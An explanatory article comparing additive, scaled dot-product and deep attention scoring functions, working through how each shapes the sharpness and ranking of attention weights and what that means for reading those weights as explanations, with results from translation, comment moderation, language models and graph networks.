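# Additive, scaled dot-product and deep attention scores: the weights they produce and how readable those weights are

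## What is an attention scoring function, and what are the three kinds?

Attention is a component of neural networks that condenses a list of vectors into a single vector by taking a weighted average. In a text model, each vector corresponds to one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the network computes new ones for every input. It first calculates a number for each token using a formula called the scoring function, then uses these numbers to get the weights.

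Three kinds of scoring function recur in research on whether attention weights are readable. An additive function is a small neural network with one hidden layer. A scaled dot-product function takes the inner product of two vectors and divides it by a constant. A deep function is a neural network with several layers. The scaled dot-product function is by far the most common today because it is used in the Transformer, the architecture behind current large language models.

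The choice of scoring function may matter for readability as well as accuracy and speed. Attention gives a weight to every word of the input, and people have long taken these weights as a sign of which words a model relied on. If only some scoring functions produce weights that support this reading, anyone who wants a readable model should choose one of those.

### Inside one attention layer

Suppose a classifier has to label the four-word film review "a dull dated film" as positive or negative. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden representations $h_1, \dots, h_4$, one per token. The encoder determines how much information about the surrounding text each $h_t$ contains. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used three encoders in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*.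 The BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text forwards and backwards, can carry information across long distances. The convolutional network combines each token with a fixed number of neighbours, and the multilayer perceptron processes each token by itself.

The scoring function now assigns each hidden representation an attention score $e_t$, which can be any real number. Say the four scores are 0, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts them into attention weights:

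$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. In the example, "dull" gets a weight of about 0.61, "dated" 0.22, and "a" and "film" 0.08 each. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, since the ratio of two weights is $\exp(e_i - e_j)$. A token that scores one point higher than another therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Terminology varies, and Wen and colleagues use both "score" and "weight" for the number after softmax.

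The layer then forms the weighted sum

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t,$$

often called the context vector, and an output layer turns $c$ into a prediction. In the classifiers of Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, the output is $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$, where $\theta$ is a learned vector (or matrix, if there are several classes) and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a probability.

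Training adjusts the encoder, the scoring function and the output layer together to predict the labels correctly. The training data doesn't normally specify which words should receive weight, so the attention weights are a by-product of fitting the labels.

Strictly, a weight on position 2 applies to the hidden representation $h_2$, not to the word "dull". Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, point out that a bidirectional recurrent encoder puts information from the whole sequence into every hidden representation, so the weight refers to the word in its context. With a multilayer perceptron as the encoder, $h_2$ depends on "dull" alone.

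### Additive attention

This kind of attention came out of machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a system that computes a new weighted average of the source representations for each word of the translation.

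The score therefore has to depend on how far the translation has got. A second vector carries this information. It is the query $q$, which in their system is the internal state of the translating network just before it produces the next word. The vector at source position $j$ with which the formula compares the query is the key $k_j$, here simply the hidden representation of that source word. The additive score is

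$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W_q\, q + W_k\, k_j).$$

The learned matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ bring the query and key to the same size, and the formula adds the results, which is why the score is called additive. The tanh function maps each component of the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The formula then weights the components by the learned vector $v$ and sums them into one number. Bahdanau and colleagues used 1,000 tanh units. They used only one hidden layer to save computation, because the scoring network has to run once for every pair of source and target words.

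On English-to-French translation, their system reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human reference translations) of 26.75, against 17.82 for a comparable system without attention. They also plotted the weights. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", skipping two words, and then moved back through the phrase one word at a time. Plots like this look like a record of what the model was doing, and they did much to establish the habit of reading weights that way.

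### Dot products, plain and scaled

A cheaper way to compare two vectors is to multiply them. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried two such scores:

$$e_j = q^\top k_j \quad \text{(dot)} \qquad\qquad e_j = q^\top W k_j \quad \text{(general, or bilinear)}$$

The dot score has no parameters and requires the query and key to have the same number of dimensions. It is high when the two vectors have large magnitudes and point in similar directions. The bilinear score puts a learned matrix $W$ between them, so it can match one feature of the query with a different feature of the key.

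In Luong and colleagues' English-to-German translation experiments, the dot score did better than the bilinear score when attention covered the whole source sentence, with a BLEU of 18.6 against 17.3. The bilinear score did better when they restricted attention to a predicted window of the source, with 19.0 against 18.0. They also tested an additive score, which they called "concat". Over the whole sentence, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 6.7, worse than the 6.1 of both multiplicative scores. This is weak evidence against additive attention, because they had simplified the function by fixing part of its weight matrix to the identity and suspected that this caused the worse result.

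Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer and with it the scaled version:

$$e_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of components in the query and the key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d$. "Attention Is All You Need" gives a practical reason for using dot products instead of additive attention. One highly optimised matrix multiplication computes the scores of all queries against all keys, whereas an additive function has to apply its tanh layer to each pair.

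In a Transformer every position in the text has a query of its own. Three learned linear maps turn the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query, a key and a value, the value being the vector that goes into the weighted average. Writing the first two maps as matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ and the $x$'s as row vectors, the score of position $j$ for position $i$ is

$$e_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}},$$

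which is Luong's bilinear form with the matrix split into two factors. The plain-looking dot product in a Transformer thus has plenty of learned parameters behind it. Each layer also runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The original model had eight per layer, each with $d = 64$, so it divided the inner products by 8.

### Deep attention

Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation*, designed deep attention to help people who moderate online comments. They worked with about 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news portal, and about 115,000 from Wikipedia talk pages. A recurrent network runs over the comment and produces a hidden representation $h_t$ for each word. The score then comes from a stack of layers:

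$$a_t^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)} h_t + b^{(1)})$$
$$a_t^{(2)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(2)} a_t^{(1)} + b^{(2)})$$
$$a_t^{(3)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(3)} a_t^{(2)} + b^{(3)})$$
$$e_t = W^{(4)} a_t^{(3)} + b^{(4)}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned. The design allows any number of layers, and tuning on held-out comments selected three ReLU layers of 128 units followed by a linear layer that outputs the score. The classifier did worse with tanh in place of ReLU. There is no query because the classifier gives a single verdict on each comment, whereas a translation is produced word by word. Wen and colleagues later added a query, feeding $W_h h_t + W_Q q$ into the stack, to use deep attention for question answering too.

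Deep attention changed accuracy very little. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance (here in percent) that the model ranks a randomly chosen rejected comment as more suspect than a randomly chosen accepted one. On the large Gazzetta test set, deep attention scored 79.58 and the same recurrent network without attention scored 79.41. On the Wikipedia comments, the scores were 97.68 with attention and 97.71 without. Their companion paper, *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017), also reports results with every word weighted equally, which lowered the scores to 77.76 and 92.85 respectively. The learned weights therefore performed better than a flat average, although a network that classified from its last hidden state did about as well without them.

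The designers were attracted to attention because it could highlight suspicious words. Five annotators marked suspicious snippets in a set of Gazzetta comments, and 841 of the comments had at least one. Pavlopoulos and colleagues defined a word's suspiciousness as the share of annotators who included it. The attention weights correlated with suspiciousness better than random numbers did, and better than a list of how often each word had appeared in rejected comments, although the training data contained no highlighted words. In innocent comments, the weights were nearly uniform.

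### What remains when there is no query

Researchers have typically compared scoring functions on tasks such as sorting comments or reviews. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) follows the usual convention of using the last hidden state of one text as the query for the other when a task involves two texts, such as a passage and a question. If a task involves only one text, the attention layer has no query and only reduces the text to one vector. This is called attention pooling, and it changes the formulas considerably.

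| Scoring function | With a query | In pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $v^\top \tanh(W_q q + W_k k_j)$ | $v^\top \tanh(W h_j + b)$ |
| Scaled dot-product | $q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}$ | $w^\top h_j$ |
| Deep | $D(W_Q q + W_h h_j)$ | $D(h_j)$ |

$D$ is the stack of ReLU layers. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applies this form of the additive pooling formula to medical records; other papers leave out the offset $b$. Pavlopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier document classifier by Yang and colleagues (2016) as a two-layer tanh version of their own design. That version is also additive pooling, so by this description additive and deep pooling differ in the number of layers and the function applied between them.

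The dot product changes most. Chrysostomou and Aletras replace the query with a trained vector, the same for every input, and keep the division by the square root. Wen and colleagues also use a trained vector, $w$, but drop the division. Both versions can express the same scores because the trained vector can absorb the constant factor, though the constant may still affect training. Both are linear functions of the hidden representation $h_j$ and measure how far it extends along one direction, which is the same for every text in the dataset. In a Transformer, the direction depends on the query and so differs between positions. Results about "scaled dot-product attention" in a pooling classifier are therefore results about a linear scorer, and may not apply to Transformers.

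The three pooling functions also differ greatly in size. For a hidden representation with 128 components, as in the comment classifier, a linear scorer has 128 parameters, an additive scorer with 128 tanh units and no offsets has 16,512, and the four-layer deep scorer has 49,665.

Most of the direct evidence comes from pooling. Wen and colleagues compared the three functions on eleven datasets, seven of which are text classification tasks without a query. All five datasets that Chrysostomou and Aletras used for additive and dot-product attention are also of this kind.

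### Measuring how sharp the weights are

Weights are sharp when a few positions hold most of the total. The simplest measure is the largest weight, 0.61 in the film review. A second measure, entropy, takes all the weights into account:

$$H = -\sum_t \alpha_t \ln \alpha_t$$

According to the mathematical monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), the entropy $H$ is close to zero when attention falls on very few positions and reaches $\ln n$ when it spreads evenly over $n$ of them. Its exponential, $\exp(H)$, is easier to picture because it is the effective number of tokens, which equals $n$ when $n$ tokens share the weight equally and 1 when a single token has all of it.

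Temperature is the usual control over sharpness. It is a number $T$ that divides every score before softmax, so that $e_t$ becomes $e_t/T$. A temperature below 1 stretches the gaps between scores and sharpens the weights, while one above 1 flattens them. For the scores 0, 2, 1 and 0 the results are:

| Temperature | Weights for "a", "dull", "dated", "film" | Largest weight | Entropy | Effective number of tokens |
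|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.08, 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 3.65 |

Temperature changes how much more weight "dull" gets than "dated", but the ranking of the words is the same in every row. Training can have the same effect as changing $T$. If it doubles the vector $v$ in an additive scorer, every score doubles, just as if $T$ had dropped to 0.5. The square root in the scaled dot-product acts as a fixed temperature.

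Both the largest weight and the effective number are useful, because two texts can have nearly the same effective number but very different largest weights. If four tokens have a weight of 0.25 each, the effective number is 4. If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a hundred others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the effective number is about 4.1, but a reader would see a single dominant word, unlike in the first text.

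### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap of attention weights can serve as an explanation of a model's prediction. Chrysostomou and Aletras, drawing on Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if a classifier labeled reviews by their punctuation, a heatmap that highlighted the commas would be faithful but unconvincing. Highlighting the word "dull" instead would make the heatmap plausible, but it would misrepresent how the classifier made its prediction.

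Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. Comparing weights with human judgement tests plausibility. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this with their annotators' snippets, and Luong and colleagues did it by scoring their models' word alignments against alignments drawn up by people. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model's own behaviour, for instance by deleting a highly weighted word and checking whether the prediction changes. Some researchers train models specifically for plausibility. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) includes the attention weights in the training objective. Such training can make a heatmap more plausible without changing what the model uses to make its predictions.

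People treat the weights as explanations anyway because they take no extra computation, there is exactly one per token, and the largest are often on words that a person would have picked. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

The arithmetic of the layer gives some reason for caution. With the linear output layer that Jain and Wallace used, the quantity behind the prediction splits into one term per token:

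$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Each token contributes its weight multiplied by $\theta \cdot h_t$, which measures how strongly its hidden representation pushes towards one class. Suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 0.5 for "dull" and 5 for "film". Then "dull", with a weight of 0.61, contributes about 0.3, and "film", with a weight of 0.08, contributes about 0.4, so the word with the smaller weight moves the prediction more. How often this happens in trained models is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

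## How sharp or flat can each function make the weights?

Because the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, how sharp the weights can become depends on how far apart the scores can lie. Suppose a scoring function can only produce scores within an interval of width $R$, and the text has $n$ tokens. The largest weight is at its highest when one token scores at the top of the interval and all the others at the bottom, so

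$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-R}}.$$

In the four-word film review, the scores ran from 0 to 2. A range that wide allows a weight of at most 0.71, and "dull" got only 0.61 because "dated" scored above 0.

All three functions can make the weights completely flat. An additive scorer weights all tokens equally if $v$ is zero, a dot-product scorer does so if the query is zero, and a deep scorer does so if the matrix in its last layer is zero. Any built-in difference between the functions must therefore be in how sharp they can make the weights.

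### The range of each score

The additive score is a weighted sum of tanh outputs, each between −1 and 1. Unit $i$ can therefore raise or lower the score by at most $|v_i|$, which gives

$$-\sum_i |v_i| \;\le\; e \;\le\; \sum_i |v_i|.$$

However large the query and key become, the additive score stays between $-S$ and $S$, where $S$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$. The scores of two tokens can therefore differ by at most $2S$.

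For the scaled dot product, it helps to write the inner product in terms of the norms of the two vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$e = \frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score lies between plus and minus $\|q\|\|k\|/\sqrt{d}$. The formula doesn't limit the norms. Doubling the query's norm doubles every score, which is the same as halving the temperature. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, therefore describe the query norm as a per-query inverse temperature. A Transformer head can thus attend sharply from one position and diffusely from another, even with the same keys.

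A deep score has no fixed limit either. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so in a network without offsets, tripling the input triples the output of every layer and hence the score. Offsets complicate this only for small inputs, because a ReLU network eventually behaves like a single linear function plus a constant as its input is scaled up. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) relies on this known property. The score then rises or falls steadily with the size of the input, unless the slope is zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers, whose final softmax runs over the classes, almost always make high-confidence predictions far from the training data. In deep attention the softmax runs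 over tokens, and by the same reasoning a token with an unusually large hidden representation could take nearly all the weight.

How much these differences matter depends on the encoder. In the gated recurrent network that Bahdanau and colleagues used, each new state is a mixture of the previous state and a tanh output. The states start at zero, so their components stay between −1 and 1. A linear pooling score $w^\top h_j$ therefore stays between $-\sum_i |w_i|$ and $\sum_i |w_i|$, which is the additive limit with $w$ in place of $v$. A deep scorer also has a finite maximum, since its input is bounded. With this kind of encoder, all three functions have a limited range, and its width depends on the learned parameters.

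### When the additive limit matters

In a text of 100 tokens, if the absolute values in $v$ sum to 2, the largest possible gap between scores is 4, and the top token's weight is at most $e^4/(e^4 + 99)$, or about 0.36. If they sum to 5, the largest gap is 10 and the top weight can exceed 0.99. The last column below gives the effective number of tokens when one token's score is at the upper limit and the other 99 are at the lower limit.

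| Sum of absolute values in $v$ | Largest score gap | Highest possible weight | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 93 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.36 | 37 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.996 | 1.05 |

The weights go from nearly flat to nearly one-hot over a small range of sums, and a sum of 5 is easy to reach. The vector $v$ has one component per tanh unit, so with the 1,000 units used by Bahdanau and colleagues, the components need an average absolute value of only 0.005. With 128 units they need about 0.04, so the limit restricts the weights only when $v$ is very small.

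Bahdanau and colleagues initialised every component of $v$ to zero, so all source words had exactly the same weight at the start of training and any sharpness had to be learned.

An additive scorer can also produce much flatter weights than its limit requires. It reaches the limit only if all the tanh units saturate, with signs that match those of $v$ for the top token and oppose them for the rest. If the units varied independently around zero, the standard deviation of the score would be at most $\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$. For 1,000 components of 0.005, that is about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the limit of 5. The same scorer with the same $v$ could therefore give almost uniform weights or put 99% on one token, depending on the learned $W_q$ and $W_k$.

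### Why Transformers divide by the square root of d

The dot product has a different problem: without scaling, its typical size depends on the dimension. Vaswani and colleagues explain this in a footnote with a short calculation. Treat each component of $q$ and $k$ as a random number, independent of all the others, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each product $q_i k_i$ then has mean $E[q_i]\,E[k_i] = 0$ and variance

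$$E[q_i^2 k_i^2] - 0 = E[q_i^2]\,E[k_i^2] = 1.$$

The dot product is a sum of $d$ such terms. They are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q^\top k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}(q_i k_i) = d$$

The dot product has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$. Dividing a random variable by a constant $c$ divides its variance by $c^2$, so dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1. Dividing by $d$ instead would reduce the variance to $1/d$, making the weights almost flat at large dimensions.

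Suppose the scaled scores for one query and five keys are 1.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.5. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so they are about as spread out as the calculation predicts. Softmax gives weights of 0.56, 0.21, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.03, and the effective number of tokens is about 3.3. With $d = 64$, as in the original Transformer, the scores before scaling are eight times larger, at 12, 4, 0, −4 and −12. Applying softmax to these gives a top weight of 0.9997 and an effective number barely above 1. The query and keys are the same in both cases, but without scaling, four of the five tokens contribute almost nothing to the average.

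Sharp weights can also slow learning. The rate at which a weight changes with its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is about 0.25 for the top token in the scaled case and 0.0003 in the unscaled one. Gradients that pass through the scores shrink by a similar factor, so training will be slow to correct a head that starts out sharp in the wrong place. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did badly at large dimensions.

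The calculation applies to vectors with random, independent components, a reasonable assumption for a network before training. Training then makes queries and keys depend on each other and can change their norms. Tao and colleagues point out that the division controls the size of the scores at initialisation but does not bound later growth. D2L's *Attention Scoring Functions*, a textbook chapter with the same derivation, notes that normalisation layers keep the norms of activations well bounded and often constant. In a Transformer, however, the matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ come after the normalisation layer, so they can still stretch its output.

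In *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) put typical bounds on the query and key norms in trained models at 15 to 20, with $d = 128$. The formula $\|q\|\|k\|/\sqrt{d}$ then gives a limit between about 20 and 35 in either direction. Even at the lower limit, two scores could differ by 40, which is effectively no restriction on the weights. But in 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the cosines between queries and keys fall in a limited range around zero, excluding the first token, which tends to attract a great deal of weight. If the cosines lie between $a$ and $b$, the largest gap between scores is only $(b-a)\|q\|\|k\|/\sqrt{d}$. For example, cosines from −0.2 to 0.2 with $\|q\|\|k\|/\sqrt{d} = 20$ allow a gap of 8, so no single token in a text of 8,000 tokens could get more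 than about 27% of the weight.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) reports the gap between the highest and lowest score in every attention head of two Gemma models, Google's open-weight language models, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. An additive scorer could produce the same average gap with absolute values in $v$ that sum to just under 3. Although every head uses the same formula, the gap varied from 0.09 to 32.74 across heads in the larger model. At the smaller model's average gap of 5.69, no token in a text of that length can get more than about 7% of the weight. At its largest gap, 14.78, one token could get 99.8%.

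### Additive and dot-product attention in translation

If unscaled dot products saturate the softmax at large dimensions, translation quality should suffer there, while additive attention should hold up. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, ran the relevant comparison. They trained recurrent networks to translate English into German on 4.5 million sentence pairs, with either an additive score or an unscaled multiplicative one. The multiplicative score was the inner product of linearly transformed query and key vectors, essentially the Transformer's score without the square root. They varied the dimension of the transformed vectors and trained each version four times. The mean BLEU scores were:

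| Dimension | Additive | Multiplicative, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.23 | 22.03 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 22.47 | 21.78 |
| 1,024 | 22.10 | 18.22 |

Additive attention performs about equally well at every dimension tested. Multiplicative attention does about as well at 128 and 256, slips a little at 512 and loses almost four points at 1,024. This fits the variance calculation, in which the standard deviation of an unscaled dot product rises from 11 to 32 over the same range. The evidence is indirect, because Britz and colleagues compared translations, not the sharpness of the weights. They also did not test a scaled version, which would have shown whether dividing by the square root of the dimension prevents the loss. They concluded that additive attention was slightly but consistently better, but at the two smaller dimensions its advantage is 0.2 points or zero, comparable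 to the variation between runs.

Other translation results don't consistently favour one function. Luong and colleagues got higher perplexity with a simplified additive score than with their dot products. *Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Using Recurrent Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared the same three scores for English-to-Igbo translation, and the plain dot product had the best BLEU score and the shortest training time per epoch. Once the scores have a sensible size, the choice of function seems to matter less for translation quality than the rest of the system does.

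In an appendix, Luong and colleagues noted that their models' weights were less sharp than those Bahdanau and colleagues had published for an additive scorer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if additive attention were inherently flatter, but it is weak evidence because the language pairs and encoders also differed. Luong and colleagues suggested that the language pair might be the cause, since German is harder to translate into than French. In their own plots, the sharpest weights came from models that restricted attention to a small window of the source sentence, which is unrelated to the scoring function.

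### Cosine scores and other bounded alternatives

One can also give the dot product a fixed range, most simply by dividing the query and the key by their norms, which leaves only the cosine of the angle between them. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* for translation between languages with little training data. They objected to the ordinary dot product because softmax responds to absolute differences between scores, however small they are in relative terms. For example, scores of 760, 752 and 750 are within about 1% of each other, but softmax gives the first token 99.96% of the weight.

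A bare cosine has the opposite defect. It lies between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a text of 100 tokens the top weight cannot exceed 0.07, as for an additive scorer whose $v$ sums to 1. Henry and colleagues therefore multiplied the cosine by a learned number $g$, which takes the place of the division by $\sqrt{d}$:

$$e = g \cos\theta$$

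"Query-Key Normalization for Transformers" starts $g$ at $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is close to the length of the longest sentences in the training data. The paper's datasets had an $L$ of 72 to 79, which makes the initial $g$ about 12.4. The largest possible gap between two scores is then almost 25, far more than a head needs to put nearly all its weight on one token, so the bound on the score doesn't limit sharpness in practice. The normalisation does prevent a large query or key norm from sharpening the weights by itself.

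Across five language pairs, this version beat the previous best system by 0.93 BLEU on average. The largest gain, 2.2 points, was for Galician to English, the pair with the least data. Henry and colleagues had also replaced another normalisation step in the network, so the cosine may not account for all of the gain. Their heatmaps of four heads were visibly more diffuse with the cosine score than with the scaled dot product, though they said this comparison was not systematic.

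Image models led to the same remedy. *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reported that a few pairs of pixels often dominated the weights of some heads in large vision Transformers. Its model instead uses $\cos\theta/\tau$, where each head learns a temperature $\tau$ that cannot fall below 0.01, so the cosine part of the score can range from −100 to 100. *TransNeXt* (2023), on another vision model, explains that such a factor is necessary because it lets the attention mechanism ignore insignificant tokens.

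Trained networks use this freedom. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that, with the same cap of 100, many scale factors reached the maximum while others dropped below 1. When the image generator learned the factor directly, without the exponential formula that Liu and colleagues used, the values typically settled between 5 and 50. Even a factor of 5 allows a top weight of 0.996 among 100 tokens.

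Many current language models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, use QK-Norm, a close relative of cosine attention. It divides each query and key by the root mean square of its components, then multiplies the components by learned gains, which are the same for all tokens. If the gains are 1, the query and key norms are at most $\sqrt{d}$ and the score lies between $-\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d}$, or ±11.3 for $d = 128$. Larger gains widen this interval. Developers adopted QK-Norm mainly to keep training stable, because growing scores can saturate the softmax and disrupt optimisation.

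Gemma 2 instead leaves the vectors unchanged and bounds the score. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), each attention layer replaces the score $e$ with $50\tanh(e/50)$, which cannot go beyond ±50. The function is almost linear near zero, so a score of 15 becomes 14.6, while a score of 100 becomes 48. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) interprets such a cap as an adaptive temperature, since it compresses large scores and barely changes small ones. The cap applies tanh after the dot product, whereas additive attention applies it before the final sum, but both limit sharpness only when the scores would otherwise exceed their bounds.

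Normalisation discards information carried by the norms. Tao and colleagues took small language models of 190 million parameters and swapped the norms of the keys between different texts, leaving their directions alone. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with QK-Norm, so the standard model had evidently been using information that was unavailable to the normalised one. Tao and colleagues propose a different bounded score that keeps this information. It computes queries and keys from sines and cosines of the input, whose combined norm is constant but whose pattern still changes with the size of the input. In models with 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.86 with this score, against 2.89 for standard attention and 2.90 for QK-Norm. The advantage is small, but it appeared at all five model sizes they tried.

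Evidence from large language models is mixed on whether bounding the scores makes the weights flatter on average. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on identical data and measured the entropy of their attention weights on 100 long documents. The models with QK-Norm had lower entropy, meaning sharper weights, than the others. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues, which Bertsch and colleagues cite, had found the reverse. Results on longer inputs also conflict. QK-Norm lowered long-context performance in the 26 models, but in *nGPT* (2024), a Transformer that normalises nearly all its vectors, removing the normalisation of queries and keys made performance on long texts worse. A bound with a learned gain can allow either sharper or flatter weights, because it caps the scores well above the level at which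 the weights are already sharp.

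## Which tokens can each function rank highest?

Softmax ranks tokens in the order of their scores at any temperature, so the scoring function and its input vectors determine which token comes first. If "dull" and "film" swapped scores in the film review, the weights would be just as sharp, but a heatmap would highlight "film".

### How the query can cancel out

Suppose a scoring function simply adds a term for the query to a term for the key, $e_j = a^\top q + b^\top k_j$, where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. Softmax then gives

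$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a^\top q)\,\exp(b^\top k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(a^\top q)\,\exp(b^\top k_m)} = \frac{\exp(b^\top k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(b^\top k_m)}.$$

The factor $\exp(a^\top q)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The weights, and therefore the ranking, are the same for every query. A translation system with this score would take the same weighted average of the source sentence for every word of the translation.

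Additive attention also adds a query term to a key term, but it does so inside each tanh unit, before $v$ combines the units. One unit is not enough to make the ranking depend on the query. Because tanh always rises with its input, $v \tanh(w_q q + w_k k)$ puts the keys in the same order for every $q$. Two units are enough. Let the query and the keys be single numbers, and take the score

$$e = \tanh(k + q) - \tanh(k - q).$$

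With $q = 1$, a key of 0 scores 1.52 and a key of 3 scores 0.04. With $q = -1$, both scores change sign, so the key of 3 ranks first. A dot product also reverses the order, because the sign of $q$ in the product $qk$ determines whether large or small keys rank first.

The nonlinearity can change how tokens rank only if it is applied before the final sum. A tanh applied to the finished score, such as the cap in Gemma 2, doesn't change the order because tanh is an increasing function.

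### Static and dynamic attention

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found this problem in a popular model, the graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It works on graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Each node in turn serves as the query, and its neighbours serve as the keys. With $h_i$ for the query node and $h_j$ for the neighbour, the GAT score is

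$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j).$$

LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive factor. Its output always rises with its input, so the order of the neighbours depends only on $a_2^\top W h_j$, which doesn't involve the query. The query can still change how sharp the weights are by pushing scores below zero, where the function is flatter. If the factor is 0.2, the gaps between negative scores shrink to a fifth, as if the softmax temperature had risen from 1 to 5.

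Brody and colleagues call a family of scoring functions static if every function in it has one key that scores at least as high as all the others for every query. They call it dynamic if it can realise any assignment of keys to queries. That is, whichever key one assigns to each query, some setting of the parameters gives every query's assigned key the highest score. GAT is static for any set of nodes. Their remedy, GATv2, moves the vector $a$ outside the nonlinearity:

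$$e_{ij} = a^\top \text{LeakyReLU}(W_1 h_i + W_2 h_j)$$

This is additive attention with LeakyReLU in place of tanh. The proof that it is dynamic relies on the standard theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough units. Such a network can therefore approximate a function that is high for each query paired with its assigned key and low for all other pairs.

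A synthetic task shows the difference between GAT and GATv2. Each of $k$ query nodes carries a letter, and each of $k$ key nodes carries a letter and a number. For every query node, the network has to output the number on the key node with the same letter. GAT with one head could not fit the training data for any $k$. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but generalised poorly. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on training and test data with one head, even with 100 keys.

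The differences are smaller on real data. Brody and colleagues also tested a version with scaled dot-product scores. The table gives some of their results. For the product and protein networks, it gives the better of the results with one head and with eight.

| Task | GAT (static) | Dot product | GATv2 (additive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused variables in code, new projects (accuracy, %) | 81.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
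| Misused variables in code, known projects (accuracy, %) | 86.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Product network (accuracy, %) | 79.04 | 76.49 | 80.63 |
| Protein network (ROC-AUC, %) | 78.63 | 72.88 | 79.52 |
| Properties of molecules (average error relative to GAT) | 0 | −9.7% | −11.5% |

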